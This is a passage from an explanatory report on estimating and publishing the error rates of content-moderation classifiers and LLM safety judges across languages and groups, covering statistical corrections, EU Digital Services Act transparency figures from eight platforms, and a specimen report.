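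Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That number is a poor general guide because the interval in the example is cut off at 100%. The judge has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, and it flags 70% of answers as unsafe. It would flag exactly that share if every answer were unsafe, so the corrected rate is 100% and the interval loses its upper half. With the same judge and 200 calibration items, a flagged rate of 50% would give an interval about 21 points wide.

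Developers could instead ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers and a large, random calibration set. If the judge's FPR and FNR are equal, both must be below about 15% to meet this condition, even when half the answers are truly unsafe. The limit falls to about 5% when 6% of answers are unsafe, and to about 1% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

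The safer a model is, the more a small mistake in the FPR matters. If the calibration set gave language A an FPR of 6% instead of 5%, the corrected unsafe rate would fall from 6.0% to 4.9%. A one-point mistake in the FNR would change it by less than 0.1 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its own method, which estimates the unsafe rate and both error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range that is plausible given the human labels.

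This reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods on a set of model answers labelled for safety. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The same calculation could use separate error rates for each language instead. The estimates are slightly biased if the true error rates lie outside the chosen ranges.

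### Prediction-powered inference and scaling by precision

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how much the judge overcounts on a random sample of answers that people have labelled, and subtracts that amount from the reported rate. It doesn't require estimating the FPR or FNR. In a typical sample of 1,000 answers in language A, 60 are unsafe and the judge flags 101, an overcount of 4.1 points. The corrected rate is 10.1% − 4.1 points = 6%.

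Another method scales the counts by precision. It multiplies the share of answers the judge flagged by the precision, then adds the unflagged share multiplied by the proportion of unflagged answers that are unsafe. In language A this is 10.1% × 53.5% + 89.9% × 0.67% = 6%. Without the second term, the estimate would be 5.4% in both languages, because the judge flags 540 unsafe answers in each, and it would hide the true gap between them.

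Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the calibration set is a random sample and the judge is better than chance but imperfect. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and applies only part of the adjustment calculated from the judge's scores, giving a poor judge less weight. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as full scaling by precision, and no method in the broad class they studied does better.

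Their variance formulas give the following 95% margins for the two-language example, if people label a random 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in each language.

| Method | Language A (true rate 6%) | Language B (true rate 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 1.5 points | ± 1.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 1.8 points | ± 3.1 points |
| PPI | ± 1.5 points | ± 1.9 points |
| PPI++ or full scaling by precision | ± 1.1 points | ± 1.5 points |

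Rogan-Gladen gives worse estimates than the human labels alone, and plain PPI gives no better ones. With PPI++, 1,000 human labels in language A give an estimate as precise as about 1,700 would without the judge. In language B, where the judge is less accurate, they match only about 1,300. When the judge is less accurate in a language, the raw scores are therefore further from the truth and the corrected scores need more human labels.

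In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge was right 60% of the time. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels for each pair, the average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++. Even the PPI++ intervals are far too wide to separate two similar models.

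### What breaks the corrections

PPI and scaling by precision require the calibration set to have the same base rate as the test. Suppose a developer corrects language A's score using an old calibration set in which half the answers are unsafe. PPI would give 12.6% and scaling by precision about 18%, although the true rate is 6%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 6%, since the FPR and FNR do not depend on how many unsafe answers the set contains. In an experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points as the base rate shifted, while a method that converts the judge's numerical scores into expected human labels was wrong by up to 14 points.

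The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by 1 − FNR − FPR, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often. When *J* is near zero, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that estimates can be badly wrong when two models share one calibration. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

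| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. The judgements were of correctness, but the same formulas apply to safety.

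Fiedler recommends checking *J* for each model, and the difference in *J* between models, before sharing a calibration. But the FPR and FNR each have to match, and a small difference in *J* does not prove that they do, because *J* depends only on their sum. A judge with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% in one language, and 15% and 30% in another, has a *J* of 0.55 in both. If the true unsafe rate is 6% in each, the judge flags 8.3% in the first and 18.3% in the second. Correcting the second score with the first language's error rates would give 24% instead of 6%.

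Even within one language, error rates can change between calibration and test. In the earlier filter example, the true unsafe rate was 2%, but the judge could miss 80% of the unsafe answers that got past the filter and so report only 0.4%, ignoring false flags. Correcting with the old FNR of 20% would raise that only to 0.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for conditions that affect the judge, such as short and long answers, and then combining the results.

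All these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the earlier benchmark with wrong labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction would change a perfect judge's accurate 6% to 7.28%, the share of answers that annotators had labelled unsafe. The corrected score estimates how annotators would label the answers. If they mistake a dialect for abuse, the corrected score will include that error, and adding more such labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

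### Why the gap between the best- and worst-served groups looks too large

Audits often summarise error rates for many groups by subtracting the lowest from the highest. This difference tends to overstate the true gap because chance tends to raise the highest measured rate and lower the lowest. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in every language and calculated the average gap that chance alone would produce.

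| Cases per language | 2 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 points | 9.7 points | 12.9 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

With 100 cases, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such measurements are on average about three standard errors, or 9.2 points, apart. The language with the highest measured error rate would show nearly 15%, even though its true rate is the same as the others'. Measuring that language again on new cases would remove the bias that comes from picking the highest result.

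Researchers usually put an interval around such a figure with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data many times and records how much the result varies. The bootstrap fails here because the gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, is never negative and is almost never exactly zero in a resample. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the bootstrap's 95% interval never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

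A permutation test estimates how likely a classifier that treats every group equally would be to produce a gap this large. The researcher shuffles the right and wrong decisions among the groups, keeping each group's size the same, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of gaps at least as large as the real one. If the test set contains many sentences built from the same template, the researcher has to keep them together when shuffling, because the classifier tends to treat similar sentences alike.

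For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in wrong flags between eleven languages was 11.2 points, close to the 11.6 or so expected by chance. The gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. The rate of missed implicit hate therefore differed between languages, but there was no sign that the rate of wrong flags did.

Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the observed gap exceeds the gap expected by chance. This excess is a poor estimate of the true gap. Suppose nine of ten groups have an error rate of 10% and the tenth has 20%, with 100 cases each. The observed gap would average about 15 points, and subtracting the 9.2 expected by chance would leave less than 6, although the true gap is 10. The subtraction removes too much because chance has less effect on which group comes last when one group really is much worse off.

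Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, propose measuring the variance of the error rates across all groups instead. Its upward bias has an exact size, the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so a researcher can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

In the ten-group example, chance produces an observed variance of about 3² = 9 squared points. Subtracting the average squared standard error, which is also 9, leaves a corrected variance of about zero. Bootstrapping this corrected figure still gives wrong results, because resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the variance of each resample.

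The test used 100 simulated groups of 50 people. When performance was equal in every group, the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary bootstrap interval and the single-corrected interval never included zero, while the double-corrected interval included it 99.7% of the time. When performance differed between groups, the ordinary interval included the true variance 15% of the time, the single-corrected interval 68% and the double-corrected interval 95%.

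The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners it correctly identified appeared to differ by race and by age. With the correction, the intervals for both race and age included zero. Some groups were tiny, so this result doesn't show that the classifier treated everyone equally. Researchers also can't tell from a variance which group is worst off, so they still need the rate for each group.

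### How many cases each group needs

For a single group's error rate, Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. If a classifier makes *x* mistakes on *n* cases, the 95% interval is

[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

The simplest textbook confidence interval for an error rate has zero width when a classifier makes no mistakes, however few cases it was tested on. If a classifier wrongly flags none of 12 harmless items, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of wrong flags runs from 0% to 24%. With ten groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true rate is about 40% if the measurements are independent.

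Sabadin and colleagues also estimated how many cases a test needs. If the error rate is 10% in most groups, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. These numbers hardly change whether the test compares 5, 10 or 20 groups.

Only harmless cases count toward the FPR, and only harmful ones toward the FNR. If 5% of a group's messages are harmful, a random shas to contain 4,000 messages to provide 200 harmful ones, and 16,000 to provide 800. The video audit had only 12 harmless clips for one group, which is far too few. Detecting a gap also takes more cases when error rates are higher, because the estimates vary more between samples. For example, detecting a 10-point difference from an FNR of 40% takes roughly twice as many harmful cases as detecting one from 10%.

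### Small and intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when a study combines characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people a system serves worst.

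An alternative is to let larger groups inform the estimate for a small one. In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted average of the group's own measured rate and the rate for similar groups. The weight on the group's own rate is

*t*² / (*t*² + *e*²),

where *t* is how much true rates typically vary between groups and *e* is the standard error of the group's own rate.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2 of a group's 12 harmless posts (16.7%) and 9% of harmless posts in similar groups. If true rates typically vary by 3 percentage points between groups, the group's own rate gets a weight of about 12% in the combined estimate, which is 9.9%. With 1,200 posts and the same measured rate, the weight would be 93% and the estimate about 16%.

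This adds some bias but reduces random error enough to make estimates more accurate on average. Herlihy and colleagues extend the idea with a regression in which each characteristic, such as age or gender, has its own effect on the error rate. Extra terms let the error rate for a combination of characteristics differ from the sum of their separate effects, but the method shrinks all these terms unless the data support them. On medical and speech-recognition data, the method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

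*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also combines information between organisations that use the same AI model. An organisation with few users in one group can use another organisation's results for that group, and they need to share only group averages and counts. Data from even one other organisation improved the estimates.

*SureMap* assumes that measured rates roughly follow a bell curve and that individual outcomes vary equally in every group. Both assumptions are doubtful for rare moderation errors in small groups. The standard deviation of individual outcomes is 10 percentage points when the error rate is 1%, but 49 when it is 40%. For very small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable and instead uses a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about likely rates.

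Pooling works badly when a classifier treats a small group differently from the groups it resembles. A filter might handle most posts by gay men and most posts in African American English correctly, but wrongly flag posts by gay men who write in that dialect because they use reclaimed slurs that its training data lacked. With only a dozen posts from these men, a pooled estimate would stay close to the low error rates of the two larger groups. Evaluators would need a larger sample of harmless posts from these men to tell whether the filter treats them differently.

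## What platforms and laboratories publish, and what a full report would contain

To check whether a classifier treats two groups alike, an outsider needs its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) for each group, and the number of cases used to calculate each rate. European law makes large social media platforms publish some of these figures. AI laboratories mostly publish safety scores, which are hard to interpret without the error rates of the judge that assigned them.

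### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Small companies are exempt. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these figures down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

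Companies at first chose their own formats. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat described their systems in words rather than numbers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) then introduced a common template with rows for accuracy, precision and recall (1 − FNR). Very large platforms published their first reports on this template in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025.

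The template does not specify how to draw the sample used to calculate these figures. Its instructions are to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on harmful content that the classifier did not remove. If the sample contained only removed posts, recall would always be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision.

Precision is also a poor measure for comparing languages, because it depends on each language's base rate. The Commission lists the false positive rate only as an example of what a platform may discuss in a free-text field.

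There is no column for the number of cases either. A recall of 80% in Maltese could come from catching 8 of 10 harmful posts, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%, or from catching 8,000 of 10,000. A platform can give the number of cases in the column for contextual information, but software that compares the rates across platforms would miss it.

The required breakdown also leaves out many groups discussed so far. Several guard models missed much more hate in Arabic than in most other languages, but Arabic is not an official EU language. Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, are not official EU languages either. The Commission asks platforms to describe how errors vary between demographic categories only "where possible".

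### What eight platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports from eight platforms. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own overall results. The last is the share of harmful items the sample must have contained if all three results came from the same sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items |
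|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

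The implied share follows from counting the errors. For every harmful item, there are on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) / precision wrong flags. With *b* for the share of harmful items,

*b* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The results suggest that the platforms used very different samples. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, in which harm is rare, so accuracy rounds to 100% even though the classifier misses 48% of the harmful posts. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which only about 4% of the videos were harmless, and the classifier would have wrongly flagged roughly 60% of those. Rounding in the published figures makes this false positive rate very uncertain. TikTok's high precision is therefore weak evidence that it rarely flags harmless videos.

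Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe one sample. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would require an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the figure Snapchat reports. The figures may be averages over several classifiers or countries, and such averages need not be consistent with each other. Other platforms' figures may also be averages of this kind.

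YouTube's classifier would have caught about one harmful item in 670. A program that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. YouTube might have counted a video as missed if software flagged it but a person decided to remove it, so the figure does not necessarily mean that YouTube leaves nearly all harmful videos online. YouTube also gave ranges instead of single values, and reported advertisements separately.

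Even the word "accuracy" can be misleading. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, describes TikTok's 97.6% figure as high accuracy but explains it as the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed, which is precision. TikTok's reported accuracy is almost six points lower.

The language breakdown was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered 7. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn reported figures for 22 languages, but in another that it reported them by country.

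Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content, so it used the country as a substitute. This works poorly in countries where people speak several languages. A figure for Belgium would combine posts in Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Germany would include posts in Turkish and Arabic. A classifier could fail badly in one of these languages without changing the national average much.

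### The EU's database of decisions

The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record every decision to restrict a user's content, the reason for it, and whether software made the decision. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025. In principle, researchers could use these records to check the totals in the platforms' reports.

Trujillo and colleagues did this for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. The two sources should give the same totals.

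| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The sources are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on the content the day it appeared. The researchers consider this implausible and suspect separate teams at some companies prepare the two sets of data.

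These discrepancies make it unclear which decisions the classifiers' error rates cover, since a platform that counts its automated decisions in two ways could have sampled from either set. They do not show that the error rates are wrong. Even complete records would not reveal an error rate, because the database omits the posts themselves, which are needed to judge whether a removal was correct, and everything that platforms left online.

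### Why removals and appeals are not enough

Most other figures in transparency reports are counts of removals, complaints and appeals. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety at Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that such counts cannot show how well moderation works. In one of Davy's examples, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. This could be because users posted more of it, Meta got better at finding it, or Meta began to remove more permitted content.

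The number of successful appeals more than doubled, while the total number of appeals stayed level. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but appeals can't show by how much, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others.

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in one language and 4,000 in another. If users appeal 20% of the removals in the first language and 5% in the second, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will report 200 successful appeals in each. The second group might appeal less because the form is not in its language, or because earlier appeals got no result. In that case, poor treatment of a group could make the platform's appeal figures look better by discouraging appeals.

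Missed harm is even harder to see in these counts. People can complain when a platform rejects their report of a post, but harmful posts that nobody reports do not appear in the figures. Davy compares them to crimes that victims never report to the police. Unlike criminologists, a platform can draw a random sample of everything on its service and have people label it.

Davy calls the accuracy figures published under Article 15(1)(e) essentially meaningless and writes that the Commission's template did not touch on how metrics are defined. This is too strong in one respect, because the template names precision and recall, the measures Davy wants. But it leaves the sampling to each platform, and the spread of implied samples in the first reports supports the criticism. Davy is also right that the required figures cover only automated moderation, so a platform with an excellent classifier could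 report good figures even if its human reviewers were poor.

### Facebook's objection

In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted it to publish reversal rates on appeal, but warned that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". By Davy's account, Facebook gave a non-committal answer and argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

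In the test of eleven languages described earlier, French native speakers labelled more than half of the supposedly harmless contrast cases as hateful. If reviewers disagree more in one language than in another, a gap in error rates may partly reflect disagreement about how the policy applies to ambiguous cases.

Facebook's objection is a good reason to distrust a single precise figure, but it doesn't justify publishing none, because platforms can measure and report ambiguity. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 removed posts. They all agree that 850 removals were correct and 60 were wrong, but disagree about the other 90. The platform could report a precision between 85% and 94%, depending on how it counts the disputed cases. Publishing that range for each language would also show where the policy needs to be clearer.

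Meta has since published one of the measures, the precision of its removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Because nearly all content is harmless, this implies an FPR of roughly 0.1% or less. The rate could be much higher in some languages, which neither this worldwide average nor Meta's later claim of 13% fewer mistakes would show.

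One company can also publish very different precision figures. Facebook's European report gives a precision of 96%, or one wrong decision in 25, compared with about one in ten worldwide. These figures do not show that Facebook makes fewer mistakes in Europe, because the European figure covers six months of automated moderation in the EU, while the worldwide figure covers three months of removals.

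Meta also reported in its announcement that its estimates of how much nudity and violent content people saw had risen. It attributed the rise largely to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. A change in labelling can therefore look like a change in harm. Relabelling part of an older sample under the new procedures would show how much of the rise came from labelling.

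### Model cards and laboratory figures

The usual template for reporting results by group is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format. A card describes the model's intended uses and gives its performance separately for different groups and combinations of groups. One of the paper's two example cards covers Perspective API's toxicity classifier and gives results for comments that mention different identities.

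The system cards that AI laboratories publish with new models cover much more, from cyberattacks to deception, but a long document can be less informative about moderation errors than a small table of the relevant error rates. OpenAI's safe completion rate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a safety test score, so interpreting it requires knowing what mistakes the graders make. Publishing only how often the graders agree with people would not be enough, since agreement can be high simply because nearly all answers are safe.

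Laboratories may report how often a filter is triggered, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, which helps users estimate how often they will encounter it. To estimate the false positive rate, the company would also have to label a random sample of sessions, including ones that triggered nothing. A breakdown by subject would be especially informative for a filter like Fable 5's original biology safeguard, since most of its wrong flags would affect people with biology questions.

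Developers of guard models often publish F1 scores, sometimes by language. On a test set that is half harmful, a model with an F1 of 0.80 could have an FPR of 43% and an FNR of 5%, which would flag too much harmless content for a public chatbot. It could also have an FPR of 4% and an FNR of 31%, which would let through almost a third of the harmful content. Publishing the four counts behind the score (true and false positives, true and false negatives) would take no extra work and would let readers calculate the rates they need.

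### A specimen report

The table below is a filled-in report for an invented chatbot. It covers the filter that screens users' messages and a safety test of the model without that filter. The test uses the earlier example in which the judge misses far more unsafe answers in language B. All ranges are 95% intervals from the methods in the section on estimation.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
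| **Filter** | | |
| Group definition | Messages mainly in language A | Messages mainly in language B |
| Source of messages | Random sample of one month's use | Random sample of one month's use |
| Source of labels | Three native speakers, majority vote | Three native speakers, majority vote |
| Messages on which labellers disagreed | 6% | 11% |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless messages | 15,200 | 15,200 |
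| Harmful messages | 800 | 800 |
| FPR | 2.0% (1.8% to 2.2%) | 6.0% (5.6% to 6.4%) |
| FNR | 10% (8.1% to 12.3%) | 30% (26.9% to 33.3%) |
| **Safety test** | | |
| Answers scored by the judge | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random answers also labelled by people | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Safe and unsafe answers among these | 1,880 and 120 | 1,820 and 180 |
| Judge's FPR | 5.0% (4.1% to 6.1%) | 5.0% (4.1% to 6.1%) |
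| Judge's FNR | 10% (5.8% to 16.7%) | 40% (33.1% to 47.3%) |
| Raw unsafe rate | 10.1% | 9.95% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 6.0% (5.2% to 6.8%) | 9.0% (7.9% to 10.1%) |

The filter makes both kinds of error more often in language B, where its FPR is 4 percentage points higher and its FNR is 20 points higher. As with group Z in the earlier example, a different threshold would not fix this, so the developer needs a better classifier for language B or human review.

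In the safety test, the corrected scores show that the model is less safe in language B, and their intervals do not overlap. A reader who doubts the correction can repeat it from the counts.

A complete report would also name the versions of the policy, filter and judge, since changing any of them can change the results. It should state how the system handles messages in several languages. The Commission's template has a sensible rule for this. A German video with English subtitles counts as English if only the subtitles break the rules, and as both languages if the speech does too.

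The same format would work for dialects or for texts that mention a particular identity, but the group definition would need more explanation, because the earlier audits showed that different ways of identifying or producing the texts are not interchangeable. Text labeled "African American English" could be text that speakers of the dialect identified, that software classified as the dialect, or that a language model rewrote from standard English.

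### The costs of publishing

Labelling takes a lot of work. The specimen needs 18,000 labelled items per language, or 54,000 judgements if three people label each item. At one minute per judgement, that is 900 hours. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take 21,600 hours, about a year's work for 12 people. Very large platforms have to report twice a year.

That is a small expense for Meta, which already labels samples to estimate how much harmful content people see, but a large one for a small developer of an open guard model. Most of the cost comes from finding enough harmful messages. A developer can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling more heavily from messages with high scores and then weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. It still has to label some low-scoring messages, or it would overlook the harmful messages that the classifier scored lowest.

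Privacy is a harder problem. Labellers would read real conversations, some about health or abuse. Reporting by race or sexual orientation would also require the company to collect or guess information that many users would rather not give it. Users could volunteer it for a study, but those who did might differ from the rest. Contrast cases don't require personal data, but they only show how a classifier handles chosen sentences, not how often it misclassifies real users' messages. It would make sense for most companies to start by reporting error rates by language, which they can usually detect from the text, and to leave identity to smaller studies with consent.

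Publishing a filter's weaknesses could help people evade it. An abuser who learned that the FNR was 30% in language B would know to use that language, and someone who knew the exact threshold and could see a message's score might reword the message until it passed. This objection is strongest for filters against catastrophic misuse, where a single evasion could do great harm. A company could give those figures only to auditors, or wait to publish them until it has improved the filter.

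For ordinary hate speech and harassment, the objection is weaker. Outside researchers have already measured such weaknesses by sending labelled texts to commercial services, and abusers can experiment in the same way. The EU also requires very large platforms to publish recall by language, which reveals the false negative rate. Reporting errors is compatible with some secrecy. MLCommons keeps the make-up of its *AILuminate* evaluator confidential but allows for the evaluator's mistakes in an error band.

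Once a figure becomes a target, companies may improve it without improving moderation. The easiest way to raise precision is to remove only the most obvious violations. In Gao's comparison of judges, the most precise judge missed 83% of the harmful answers. A company judged only on its error gap between groups could close the gap by making the filter worse for the better-served group. Publishing FPR and FNR together for every group makes both tactics visible.

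A full report would not reveal whether the developer chose the test set to produce a good result. The developer could fill the harmless half with recipes and weather reports and get a false positive rate near zero in every language. Very large platforms must already undergo an independent audit every year, but Davy finds that the first audit reports barely address how to measure the effectiveness of moderation. Auditors could draw the sample themselves after the reporting period has ended, when the company can no longer adjust its classifier to the test.
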